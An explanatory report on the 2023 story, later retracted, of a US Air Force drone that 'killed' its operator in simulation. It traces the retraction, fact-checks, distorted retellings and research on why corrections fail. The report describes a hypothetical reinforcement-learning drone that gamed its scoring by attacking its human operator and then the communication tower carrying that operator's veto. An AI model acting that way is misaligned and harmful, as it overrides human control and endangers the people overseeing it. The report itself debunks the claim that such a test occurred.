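# The "AI drone killed its operator" story and its circulation after the retraction

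## What did Colonel Hamilton say, and what did he take back?

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a defence conference in London about a computer simulation in which a drone "killed" its human supervisor for keeping it from scoring points. On 2 June he said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story was a thought experiment, a scenario that people reason through without running any software, and no drone killed anyone. The Air Force gives the same account. By the time of the retraction, news outlets and social media accounts in many countries had passed the story on as the result of a real test.

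### The speaker and the summit

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, held its Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, the two senior editors of the Society's magazine, wrote about it on 26 May in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They counted just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates from the armed services, industry, universities and the press. Artificial intelligence was one of many subjects, which ranged from the war in Ukraine to hypersonic missiles.

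Hamilton's record gave his audience little reason to take "we were training it in simulation" as a hypothetical. Besides his AI post, he commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing drones and autonomous aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*. He was a test pilot and had earlier directed the Air Force's AI Accelerator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to an official photo caption from the U.S. Air Force (2024), which shows that he still held his AI post and his command seven months after the retraction. He had worked on software that takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground, and by 2023 he was helping to test F-16s that could fly and dogfight by themselves.

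### The story as the Society published it

Hamilton's talk takes up only a few paragraphs of a long article, under a heading about whether Skynet, the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films, is already here. Robinson and Bridgewater presented the talk as a warning against relying too much on AI. Hamilton described AI as easy to deceive and prone to find "highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal", and used the drone as his example.

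In the story, the drone's mission was to suppress enemy air defences by finding and destroying surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites. A human operator made the final decision on each proposed strike, giving a "go" or a "no-go".

The trainers used reinforcement learning, in which a system collects points for certain outcomes and, over many attempts, shifts towards whatever behaviour collects the most. The drone got points for destroying missile sites. Sometimes it identified a site correctly but the operator refused the strike, so it got no points. Robinson and Bridgewater quoted Hamilton as saying, "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective."

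In Hamilton's account, the trainers then changed the scoring so that the drone would lose points for killing the operator. The drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders, so the operator could no longer call off a strike. The scoring had no penalty for destroying the tower. Hamilton concluded that nobody can discuss AI and autonomy without also discussing ethics.

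The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval for any lethal strike could have attacked the operator, unless it could rewrite its own limits. But the story was clearly presented as an account of a test that had taken place. Robinson and Bridgewater introduced it as "one simulated test", and the sentences they quoted are in the first person and the past tense ("we were training it", "we trained the system").

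No recording or transcript of the talk is public, so the only source for Hamilton's wording is the Society's report. The Royal Aeronautical Society (2023) released a podcast about the summit on 26 May, but in it two editors discuss the event with each other. There is still fairly good reason to trust the quotation, because when Hamilton contacted the Society a week later, he said he had misspoken and did not say that the editors had misquoted him.

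### From 26 May to 2 June

The summary went online on Friday 26 May, but few people outside the defence world noticed it for several days. On Wednesday 31 May, social media accounts began to post screenshots of the drone passage, as Alex Hollings recounts in Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI took the world by storm*. Many of the posts left out that the alleged events had happened in a simulation. A widely shared tweet, preserved in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), retold the whole plot in five short sentences, and the word "simulation" appeared only in the attached screenshot.

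News outlets picked up the story on Thursday 1 June. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* probably spread most widely. Channel 4's FactCheck team counted tens of thousands of social media interactions with it within hours of publication. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. At 8:37 that evening, Vice put quotation marks around "kills" and added details to make clear that no human had died. Defense News reporters asked Hamilton's test wing for an interview the same day and learned that he was unavailable, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*.

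The Air Force issued its denial on Thursday evening, according to a news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI in conflict*. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson at the Pentagon, told Insider that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She added that it appeared the colonel's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". "Anecdotal" was an odd word to choose, since an anecdote is usually about something that happened. She was more definite in statements to other outlets, calling the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation".

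On Friday 2 June the Society added Hamilton's retraction to its web page, and Robinson publicised it on Twitter. Vice had rewritten its story and headline by 7:30 that morning. The summary had gone uncorrected for a week, but the story had circulated widely for only about two days.

### What the retraction withdrew and what it kept

The retraction is a single paragraph, partly in Hamilton's own words and partly in the Society's paraphrase. The Society wrote that Hamilton "admits he 'mis-spoke'" in his presentation. According to the retraction, the rogue drone story was a thought experiment "from outside the military", based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes", and the Air Force had run no such simulation. The Society also reported Hamilton as saying that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

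Hamilton withdrew the claim that a test took place, whether in live flight or in a computer model, so the story can't be defended by saying that the test was "only" virtual. The training, the changed scoring and the second attack on the tower made the story sound like a finding, but they are things that somebody imagined a drone might do.

Hamilton still maintained that a drone might behave as he had described. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" in order to see that this was "a plausible outcome", and that the example, though hypothetical, "illustrates the real-world challenges posed by AI-powered capability". He knew the field well, but after 2 June his audience had only his judgement that the story was plausible and could no longer take it as something that had been observed.

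In his retraction, Hamilton said the thought experiment came from outside the military, but he did not name a person, institution or publication, and Full Fact could not find out more. He also did not explain why he had said "we trained the system" if the scenario came from others.

The Air Force's explanations do not quite fit together. Hamilton said he had misspoken. Stefanek said others had taken his comments out of context. Two weeks later, a spokesperson blamed "inaccurate reporting" in a reply quoted in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023). If Hamilton misspoke, the Society's editors reported him correctly and the error was in his talk. Some later posts and headlines did distort the story, but the published wording supports Hamilton's version, since no missing context would turn "we were training it in simulation" into a hypothetical.

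On 2 June, in an update about Stefanek's first statement, The War Zone raised the possibility that the denial was wrong. A press office at Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, especially one done entirely on computers. That is a reasonable doubt about Stefanek's statement on its own, but it applies much less to Hamilton's, since he commanded the operations group at Eglin, oversaw AI testing for the service, and would have been among the first to know. Both had an interest in ending an embarrassing episode, and nobody outside the Air Force has checked its records. But the only evidence that a test happened was Hamilton's own account, which he retracted.

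### Why the fact-checkers gave different verdicts

Five fact-checking teams examined the story in the days that followed. They all relied on the Society's summary, the Air Force's denial and the retraction. Their verdicts seem to disagree mostly because they checked different statements.

PolitiFact's *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (Tuquero, 2023) checked an Instagram video in which the YouTuber Philip DeFranco described the drone's behaviour in simulations as fact. The retraction directly contradicts that, and PolitiFact rated the claim "False". Lead Stories, another American fact-checking site, checked an Instagram post that showed Vice's original headline. In *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, Dillard (2023) asked whether a drone had killed its operator in an Air Force simulated test and answered, "No,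 that's not true".

The posts examined in Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) made hardly any factual claim. One read "Literally, Skynet" and another "Where were you when they took over?" Reuters treated them as referring to the news that an Air Force official had told such a story. It rated them "Missing context" because he had told the story, but the posts left out that he had since taken it back.

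Full Fact and Channel 4 gave no one-word rating and were more open about what they could not check. Full Fact wrote that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force, or organisations working with it, might have run, and concluded that there was "no evidence that the incident occurred as originally described". Channel 4 had no access to internal documents either, but it counted Hamilton's retraction and the Air Force's denial together as "strong evidence" that the simulation never took place.

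Channel 4's wording fits the evidence best. "False" is a fair short version of it, though slightly more certain than a denial by the party concerned can justify. "Missing context" is accurate for the posts Reuters chose, but it is the easiest verdict to misread, because someone who sees only the label could conclude that the test happened and the posts just left out some details. A smaller problem with PolitiFact's rating is that Tuquero's closing line rejects the claim that a drone "killed its operator and took out a communication tower" without mentioning a simulation, so on its own it reads like a denial of a real death.

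### A death, a simulation and a thought experiment

Retellings of the story mix up three claims that need very different evidence.

Hamilton never said that a person died, and Channel 4 stressed that the operator and the tower were imaginary from the start. The claim of a death came from careless retelling. TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, for example, reports a death in its headline, but the article itself quotes Hamilton's account and includes Stefanek's denial.

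Another claim, which Hamilton made in London and withdrew on 2 June, is that a simulated operator was "killed". For this to be true, somebody must have built a computer model of the mission, trained a system in it and recorded an attack on whatever represented the operator. No one would have been hurt, but the result would be evidence of how a trained system behaves, and other researchers could ask for the code and the scoring rules.

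The remaining claim, that somebody imagined this could happen, is the only one of the three that Hamilton did not retract. A thought experiment can show that a scoring rule has a loophole, but not that any drone has exploited it or how often one would.

In military speech, the distinction between a simulation and a thought experiment can be unclear. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that when he first heard the story, he assumed Hamilton meant a seminar war game. Officers nickname these games after "a bunch of guys sitting around a table", and participants talk through a "what if". Someone in such a session might well say "so we train it not to kill the operator" without any software being involved. Shanahan's guess would explain Hamilton's phrasing better than anything the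 Air Force has offered, although it fits poorly with a scenario "from outside the military". DefenseScoop asked the Air Force for an interview with Hamilton and received a two-line statement instead.

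## Where has the story been told as a real test since then?

Two writers who followed the story in June 2023 reported that people kept telling it as a real test after the retraction, but neither named a speaker, video or article. There is no confirmed case from 3 June 2023 or later of anyone presenting the test as real and leaving out the denial. The misleading versions still online are mostly news reports from the first days of June, and many of them carry a correction below the headline.

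A telling counts as a repeat if it was published or spoken after 2 June 2023, the day of the retraction, and presents the test as something the Air Force ran. The date matters because a reporter who trusted the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary on 1 June made an understandable mistake, while somebody who told the same story three weeks later had missed or ignored a public correction. The rule excludes old reports that nobody corrected, versions that include the denial, and versions that call the test hypothetical, though some of these mislead readers just as badly.

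### What became of the first reports

Some of the largest outlets changed their coverage within about a day. The Guardian (2023) at first described "a virtual test staged by the US military", a wording that survives in a copy of the article posted to an Italian university's mailing list. By Friday 2 June the newspaper was reporting the denial, and the broadcaster Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023) cited it. Vice had rewritten its headline by then and also carried the retraction. According to Infopackets' *USAF Retracts Claim AI Drone Killed Operator in Sim*, the Society confirmed by email to Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that Hamilton had misspoken.

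Publishers change web addresses less readily than headlines, because a new address can break existing links. Al Arabiya's headline is a denial, but the page's address still contains "kills operator". The War Zone put "Thought Experiment" into its headline, but its address still describes a drone that "went full terminator" in an Air Force test. The article's opening sentence also still has a US officer saying that a drone attacked its controllers in a simulated test.

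Other outlets corrected the text but left the headline mostly unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* reports in its second paragraph that the simulation never happened. The car site Jalopnik added "Update" in brackets to its headline, *AI Drone Decided Human Operator Was The Real Threat To Its Mission*, and kept the rest. The military news site Task & Purpose did something similar with *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. A copy of that story on an electronics forum includes the denial, Hamilton's retraction and a note that Task & Purpose (2023) updated the piece on 2 June. Its headline is defensible because an Air Force officer did say this, but most people who see only the headline will think it reports a real test.

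TweakTown is the worst of these. Its headline is about a death, though the line below it mentions a simulation and puts "killing" in quotation marks. The article never gives Hamilton's retraction, and its writer treats his account and the Air Force's denial as "conflicting stories". A reader who finishes it could reasonably think Hamilton was standing by his account.

In two cases the correction itself was wrong. The Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, added an editor's note to its article *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone ‘Killed’ Human Operator During Simulation Test*, saying it had updated the story with Hamilton's clarification. But the opening still describes a simulated test that the Air Force conducted, and a later paragraph says Hamilton clarified that the death was simulated in a "hypothetical" exercise. The article then presents the Air Force's statement as an attempt to correct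 reports that somebody had really died, although the statement, quoted in the next lines, denies that any such simulation took place. Readers could therefore come away believing that the Air Force had confirmed the test.

Infopackets, a computer help site, made a related mistake. Its headline and first paragraphs are accurate, but a later section contradicts them by saying the Society clarified that the test "was a simulation" rather than a live test. Infopackets names Vice as its source and probably mixed up Vice's two corrections, the first about whether anyone had died and the second about whether there had been a test.

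OutKick, an American sports and culture site, reported the denial but told its readers to doubt it. Its article *AI Military Drone 'Kills' Human Operator During Test, Signals Major Issue* argued that Hamilton's details were "way too specific" to be invented. That reasoning is weak, because a thought experiment about a scoring rule also has to specify what earns points, who can refuse a strike, and what happens after the penalty changes.

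Some outlets published the correction as a separate article. The Greek technology site iGuRu.gr first reported a simulated test run by the US Air Force. On the morning of 3 June it ran a new piece, *Δολοφόνος AI drone που δεν σκότωσε* ("Killer AI drone that did not kill", 2023), saying it had republished an Insider story that the Air Force had since denied. The Western Journal, another conservative American site, also ran two stories, *Skynet* and, the following week, *Air Force Colonel Denies AI Drone Killed Pilot So It Could Accomplish*. This is an honest way to correct a report, but the first story keeps its headline and its place in search results, and readers who find it may never see the second.

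The software developer Simon Willison handled it better on his blog. Willison (2023) quoted the Society's summary on 1 June and later added a bracketed update directly below the quotation, saying that the story had turned out to be a thought experiment.

The clearest example of an uncorrected article is on the website BreezyScroll. It presents the story as a military simulation that "went bad" and calls the drone's behaviour "findings". A copy from July 2024, more than a year after the retraction, still did not include the denial. The article is undated, but its writer relied on a Business Insider story. Insider had the Air Force's denial by the evening of 1 June, so the writer probably worked from an earlier version. If so, the article dates from before the retraction and was left uncorrected, rather than being a later retelling.

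### How the details changed

Most of the changes to the plot also go back to the first reports. In Hamilton's account, the drone attacked a communication tower. In The Defense Post's *US AI-Enabled Drone Attacked Its Operator in Simulated Test*, it "destroyed the control tower", and in iGuRu.gr's correction it fires at several control towers. This matters because a communication tower can be an unstaffed mast, while a control tower normally has people working in it.

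The Defense Post also changed the design of the supposed test. Hamilton said the operator sometimes refused a strike, but in The Defense Post's version the operator's job was to call off any strike so that the testers could see how the drone would react. This makes the story sound like a planned experiment on disobedience. The drone then came up with an instruction of its own. BreezyScroll worded such an instruction as "Kill anyone who gets in your way." The Society's summary contains no such order, and the drone there has only its points and its target.

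Other writers described the drone as a physical vehicle. The Western Journal wrote that the AI turned on its operator and drove "the vehicle to kill him", although it said this happened in a simulated event. On 2 June, the Indian news site Firstpost went further in *Rogue Weapon*, writing that the drone carried out moves that would have been deadly "had it been equipped with live ammunition". That wording describes a real aircraft on a range with its weapons unloaded, which Hamilton never claimed. The same article also reports the Air Force's denial.

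The story also grew in scale and authority. Robinson and Bridgewater's summary mentioned one simulated test, but Tom's Hardware wrote that the drone reached its conclusion "at several points in several simulations". The technology site Ubergizmo (2023) turned attacks on one operator and one tower into attacks on "U.S. personnel and infrastructure". On 1 June, the drone news site DroneXL (2023) attributed the story to "official statements". The Daily Wire wrote that the Air Force had warned military units against relying heavily on autonomous weapons, when a colonel had only given a talk at a conference.

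Two changes damage the logic of the scenario. In TweakTown's version, the drone destroys missile sites even after the operator says no, but a drone that could ignore a refusal would have had no reason to attack the operator. In OutKick's version, the drone attacks the tower to hide that it killed the operator, whereas in Hamilton's account the attack only blocked further orders.

Nearly all of these changes make the event more physical, more frequent or more official. Careless copying alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction, such as a drone that only threatened its operator or a test that somebody stopped in time.

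Each retelling at second or third hand was another chance for these changes to enter the story. The Ukrainian site Mezha.Media, for example, took its report that a drone "went out of control" from PC Gamer, a video game magazine. Copies also preserve the version that was current when they were made. An undated post on a small social network still has Vice's original headline, "Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator", with the hashtag #skynet, though Vice has since changed the wording.

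### Tellings after the retraction

The earliest account of people repeating the story comes from Per Axbom, a Swedish writer on digital ethics. On 4 June 2023, two days after the retraction, he posted that the story was "purely fictional" and that he was already seeing people refer to it "in writing and in talks", but he named no one. Alex Hollings, writing for Sandboxx a few weeks after the story broke, described a great many posts and videos on Twitter, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube that presented it as "objective fact" despite the corrections, but he did not link to any of them.

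Both men knew about the retraction and were describing what they saw around them, and Axbom's remark is close enough in time to be more than a vague memory. But both were arguing that falsehoods spread faster than corrections, so they had reason to notice examples and may have overcounted them. Some of the posts they saw may also have been a few days old. Their accounts make it likely that people were still repeating the story in June 2023, but don't show how often or for how long.

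The best-documented social media cases date from the cut-off or just before it. The tweet that Full Fact examined had been shared hundreds of times, but it was circulating before news of the retraction had time to spread. The Instagram video of Philip DeFranco that PolitiFact rated "False" dates from 2 June. DeFranco may well have recorded it before the Society updated its page, so it would be unfair to say he ignored the retraction.

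Among articles, *An AI controlled drone killed, didn't kill its operator in battle simulations* (Griffin, 2023) comes closest to repeating the story as a real test. Matthew Griffin, a futurist who runs the 311 Institute, published it on 17 June 2023. It opens with a drone that "killed" its operator in a simulation "conducted by the US Air Force". Griffin placed this straight after a report that a Turkish drone had hunted down and killed people in war without human oversight, so the imagined attack reads like the next in a series of real events. But the words "killed, didn't kill" in the title show that he knew somebody disputed the story, so the article is at worst a muddled telling rather than a clear claim that the test was real.

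The special operations news site SOFX published a similar mixture a day after the retraction. *Air Force Officer Reveals Alarming AI Drone Attack on Operators* (2023) opens by describing a simulated test in which the attack occurred. It then calls Hamilton's example "hypothetical" and notes that the Air Force denies conducting the test, but it still treats his talk as a "disclosure" that calls the human veto over lethal force into question. Ubergizmo's June 2023 report describes a simulated test that Hamilton "shared", but without the exact day of publication, it could have appeared before or after the retraction.

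On 29 June, Matt Warman, a Conservative MP who had once been a minister partly responsible for AI, told the story in the British Parliament while opening a general debate, recorded in the House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He introduced the drone as an example of "AI going rogue" and described the points, the refusal, the killing and the attack on the tower, which he also changed to a "control tower". He then told the House that the colonel had misspoken and that "no such experiment ever took place", adding that some of those present might have believed the story seconds earlier.

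Warman used the story to show how easily people can be misled, and he got the important part right. His further claim that AI was already damaging public trust is less convincing, because AI had nothing to do with how this falsehood started.

Longer articles from later in 2023 handled the story with more care. *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, in the science magazine Undark, opened with the London summit, where Hamilton "seemed to describe" a disturbing simulation. Readers saw the hedge "seemed" before the plot and learned in the next paragraph that the simulation never ran. In The War Horse, a non-profit newsroom that covers the military, Stratton and Kehrt told the plot first and gave the denial two paragraphs later, together with Hamilton's insistence that the outcome was plausible. Both articles used the story to introduce a long report on military AI, and neither relied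 on it as evidence of what a drone did.

An article can include a correct disclaimer and still be inaccurate elsewhere. SPYSCAPE's *WarGPT* puts the denial and the retraction before the anecdote, which is the safest order. But it then criticizes news reports for neglecting "the part about this being a simulated test", when no simulated test took place. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* tells the whole story first and then gives the retraction in a single sentence. Its headline is better than most, because "may" presents the killing as a possibility.

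The table lists the tellings that come closest to the line, together with the careful ones from later in the year.

| Telling | Date | Wording | Does it count as a repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip DeFranco's Instagram video, checked by PolitiFact | 2 June 2023 | Describes the drone's behaviour in simulations as fact | No, same day as the retraction |
| BreezyScroll | Undated | "These findings demonstrate the terrifying potential" | Probably not; likely an uncorrected page |
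| Ubergizmo | June 2023, day unclear | "a simulated test involving an AI-controlled drone" | Undecided |
| SOFX | 3 June 2023 | "Alarming AI Drone Attack" | No, includes the denial |
| Griffin | 17 June 2023 | "a simulation conducted by the US Air Force" | Undecided; the title signals a dispute |
| Matt Warman, House of Commons | 29 June 2023 | "No such experiment ever took place" | No, gives the correction |
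| Stratton and Kehrt | Autumn 2023 | "merely a thought exercise" | No, gives the correction |
| Undark | Late 2023 | "never actually ran" | No, gives the correction |

There are no confirmed repeats in conference talks, podcasts, official testimony, books or academic papers, and none in any medium from 2024 to 2026. This is weak evidence that none exist. A few keyword searches of research databases found no paper that tells the story, but they could easily have missed a sentence in the middle of an introduction. Podcasts and later articles have been searched only superficially, and books, recorded talks, testimony and social media posts almost not at all. House of Lords debates and committee evidence, which might show whether other British politicians used the story less carefully than Warman did, are also almost entirely unsearched. The few confirmed cases all come from one month, so they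 can't be used to estimate a total.

In May 2026, almost three years after the retraction, TweakTown's page still had its original headline about a drone killing a US military official.

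## Why did the retraction not stop the story?

The best-supported explanation is that many people who saw the story probably never saw the retraction. Others saw it but kept believing or repeating the story, some because they distrusted the Air Force and some because they thought the story made a good point whether or not it had happened. Psychologists have also found that people keep relying on information after learning it was wrong, though no study appears to have tested this with the drone story.

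### Who saw the correction

Channel 4 gave a figure for Vice's article, but nobody seems to have published a comparable one for the retraction. Alex Hollings of Sandboxx wrote that the correction had gone "largely ignored" while the original kept drawing traffic, but gave no numbers.

Slashdot, a technology forum, offers the closest thing to a paired comparison because it posted both Vice's original report and the denial. The post about Vice's report drew 212 comments, and *Air Force Denies Running Simulation Where AI Drone 'Killed' Its Operator* (2023) drew 54. Comments are a poor measure of readership, and somebody added a one-line denial to the first post, so some of its readers got the correction too.

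Better evidence comes from the Balkans, where dozens of news outlets ran the story, most of them citing The Guardian, according to SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023). The fact-checkers named eleven outlets that carried the Air Force's denial and only two that included Hamilton's own clarification. The Guardian amended its article, but many of the sites that had copied the first version did not amend theirs. Some, such as the Bosnian portal Klix, published the denial as a new article and left the old one online unchanged. This was not a systematic count, but it shows how a correction gets lost when other sites have copied a story, because the newspaper can change only its own page.

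Screenshots also kept the old headline in circulation. The Instagram post that Dillard checked showed a headline that Vice had since replaced, and Reuters found people sharing the old headline after the retraction.

The story kept spreading even though corrections came quickly. An archived note from Birdwatch (2023), Twitter's system for reader-written corrections, shows that by 05:28 UTC on 2 June a volunteer had written a correction for one tweet, quoting the Air Force's denial. It is unclear whether Twitter ever displayed it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that several retractions came out very quickly but that he thought "the damage was done".

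### A retraction that kept the moral

Hamilton retracted his claim that the event had happened but insisted that it was a "plausible outcome". Someone who had shared the story as a warning about AI could therefore accept the whole retraction and still see little reason to stop.

Forever Wars, a newsletter on national security, argued in *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* that the denial "misses the point", because Hamilton, a serving colonel in charge of AI testing, still expected that such a thing could happen. One Slashdot commenter, who thought the scenario made no technical sense, found it odd that Hamilton was "still digging in". Shanahan, a retired general, told DefenseScoop that it could not have happened the way Hamilton described.

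"Misspoke" was also too mild a word for what Hamilton was retracting. People usually misspeak a name or a number, but he had described two rounds of training and two attacks. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* called his explanation confusing and concluded that he had either badly miscommunicated or made the story up.

Some reporting made the denial sound even weaker. The Daily Beast's headline, *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone DIDN’T Try to Kill*, suggests that the Air Force had changed its story. Hamilton had changed his account, but the Air Force's press office had never confirmed a test.

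All this shows that the wording confused some commentators. Without a survey, it's hard to say how many ordinary readers it affected.

### The cover-up reading

Other readers didn't believe the denial. "That's exactly what we'd expect them to say", wrote one Slashdot commenter, and another answered the news with "Of course they would." A third, who had worked on AI in the 1980s, argued that a system with a built-in model of the operator, the radio link and the targets could "understand" how they were connected and act on it. He suggested that the retraction might therefore be the fake. But his argument shows only that somebody could build such a test.

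Gizmodo stated most clearly the suspicion that the test did happen and the government did not want people to know how close it was to building Skynet, though the article added that there was no evidence for this and no real reason to believe it. Improve the News, a site that prints opposing interpretations of a story side by side, included one that accused the Air Force of trying to "blur the lines". The same passage contradicted itself by claiming that a "very similar hypothetical drone attack did happen".

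The suspicion has a sensible basis, because people are generally right to give more weight to an embarrassing admission than to a convenient denial, and Hamilton's first account would have embarrassed his employer. But both the admission and the withdrawal came from Hamilton, who, as Channel 4 pointed out, was the only source for the test. Anyone who still believes the test happened has to trust what he said in May and reject what he said in June, with no document or second witness to justify the difference. Forever Wars added that the Air Force could not have hidden the death of a service member or contractor for long. That is a good reply to people who think somebody died, but a test on a computer would be much easier to hide.

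Some people also distrusted the military's use of AI before this story appeared. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, reminded DefenseScoop of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find objects and people in surveillance footage. Google stopped working on it after employees protested. Shanahan, who helped create Maven, said that for people who already distrusted the military, Hamilton's story "confirmed their worst fears". After the retraction, he said, they moved from "it happened" to "it could have happened".

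### A colonel, a film plot and a week of warnings

On 30 May 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Screenshots of the drone story began to spread the next day. Some reporters connected the two. DroneDJ's *When bloodthirsty AI drone ‘killed’ its human operator during tests* opens with the warning and then introduces the drone with "And now".

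Scharre thought the timing mattered a great deal. He told DefenseScoop that a year earlier, the story might have interested only a few people who follow military AI. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also thought that anxiety about generative AI had amplified the story.

The story also had a named officer with a relevant job title and a plot most people knew from the *Terminator* films. All of this helps explain why the story spread so fast in the first two days, but the timing explains much less about why people were still telling it weeks later. The familiar plot probably matters more there, because it is short and easy to remember, while the correction depends on the difference between a simulation and a thought experiment.

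### Whom the story serves

The writer Cory Doctorow argued that the story survived because it was good for business. In Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, he asks why the Air Force's head of AI testing would invent a story that, on its face, is an argument against autonomous weapons and suggested his own department should close. He answers that the drone in the story is dangerous because it is clever. It works out that one person is keeping it from earning points, and then finds a way around that person. If engineers could remove that one fault, they would have a formidable weapon.

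Doctorow borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a critic of the technology industry, for criticism that repeats the seller's own boasts. His main example is Facebook, which critics accused of having "hacked our dopamine loops" to control what people do. The accusation supported Facebook's claim to advertisers that it had power over users, and drew attention away from duller complaints about tax, labour law and buying up competitors. He thinks talk of rogue AI works the same way, because investors will pay for a technology that is too powerful but not for one that does its job badly.

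Forever Wars illustrates his point, although its article is hostile to the Pentagon's AI plans. It argues that requiring human approval for a strike is only "window dressing" when a machine can get rid of the person who gives it. But it also praises the tactics of the drone, which did not exist, saying that any fighter pilot would recognise and value its instincts for attacking air defences.

Doctorow's argument is much weaker as an account of why Hamilton told the story. He calls the story a lie but has no evidence that Hamilton meant to deceive anyone, and Hamilton was not selling anything. The argument also depends on Doctorow's belief that AI was mostly good for spam and "party tricks", which was debatable in 2023 and is wrong now. A story can also make a technology look impressive without spreading for that reason.

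The Pentagon also used the story. Michael Horowitz, who ran its policy office for emerging capabilities, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment showed the department "taking safety seriously" and should increase confidence in it. Forever Wars drew the opposite conclusion, but neither argument depended on the test having happened.

### Experiments on withdrawn information

Psychologists have found that a correction can fail even with people who read and remember it. These people keep using information in their reasoning after learning that it was withdrawn, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

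In the classic experiment, which the psychologists Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that carelessly stored flammable materials had caused it, and a later one corrected this. Participants then answered open questions, some about facts and some that required them to work out what had happened. Many still blamed the flammable materials, even when they could recall the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

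*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) showed 365 Americans the warehouse fire story as a series of tweets. People who saw no correction blamed the flammable materials about three times as often as people who saw one. But roughly a quarter of those who saw a correction remembered it and still blamed the materials at least once.

They mainly tested whether it helps to explain how a false claim came about, as "he misspoke" does. Some participants read only that the claim was false, while others also read that it came from an honest mistake or from a lie. The extra explanation made no detectable difference. In a second, smaller experiment, the researchers added a story about a van crash that an early report blamed on a drunk driver. Among people who read a correction, between 18% and 25% remembered it and still blamed drink,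 compared with 50% to 81% for the warehouse fire. The effect varies too much between stories to apply a percentage from these experiments to the drone story.

Who makes a claim and who retracts it also matter. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people in Britain a made-up report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in a river. One reporter blamed a drug company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. The researchers presented each reporter as either a reliable journalist or an unreliable blogger. After 45 minutes of other tasks, participants still agreed more with the accusation if a reliable journalist had made it, and less if a reliable journalist had withdrawn it. The two effects were about equally strong, and both disappeared when participants learned who the reporters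 were only after reading what they had said.

The drone story's first source was very credible, and nearly every report gave his job title. The retraction came from the same man, so it should have been just as credible, but many readers encountered the denial as a statement from an Air Force spokesperson. People who already distrusted the military would have given that statement less weight.

Hey and colleagues attribute the effect to the picture of events that people build as they read. If a correction removes the cause of the fire without supplying another, it leaves a gap in the picture, and people tend to keep the old cause. Earlier experiments found that filling the gap with another cause, such as an electrical fault, weakens the effect but often doesn't remove it.

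The warehouse really did burn down, so readers still need a cause for the fire after the correction. In the drone story there was no attack to explain, but readers still need to know why a colonel said "we were training it in simulation". "It was a thought experiment" only partly explains that. The points, the refusal and the attack also still follow from one another after the retraction, so the reader only has to relabel them as imaginary. A cover-up would explain both the colonel's words and the denial, which may be part of its appeal, even though there is no evidence for it.

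The retraction was otherwise well made. Experiments have found that corrections work better when they repeat the claim they are correcting, and the Society's note did that. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked 74 students' eye movements and found that they read faster when a correction reminded them of the original claim, perhaps because the reminder helped them fit the new information to the old.

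The effect doesn't always appear. *Did he or didn't he?*, a 2025 study, tested whether a withdrawn accusation still damages people's opinion of a person. One of its three experiments found a small effect and the other two found none. The drone story may have affected people's opinion of the Air Force more than their understanding of an event, so the warehouse fire may not be the best comparison.

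### Lessons for officials and reporters

Most of the experts who spoke to DefenseScoop thought that the Air Force had said too little. Shanahan wanted it to put Hamilton in a room with 20 defence reporters and let him explain what he had meant and how the military tests AI. He called the silence a "lost opportunity". Scharre said the Defense Department's instinct was to put up a "defensive shield", and he wanted the military, AI safety researchers and the public to talk more. At a briefing, reporters could have asked Hamilton where the scenario came from and why he had said "we", which the retraction did not explain. It would probably not have persuaded anyone who expected the Air Force to lie.

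Reporters could have asked more questions before they published. Scharre's first reaction to the story was "what actually happened?", and Gizmodo noted afterwards that nobody had explained what kind of simulation it was or which AI program had supposedly gone wrong. According to SEE Check, the Guardian contacted the Society and the Air Force but published before either replied.

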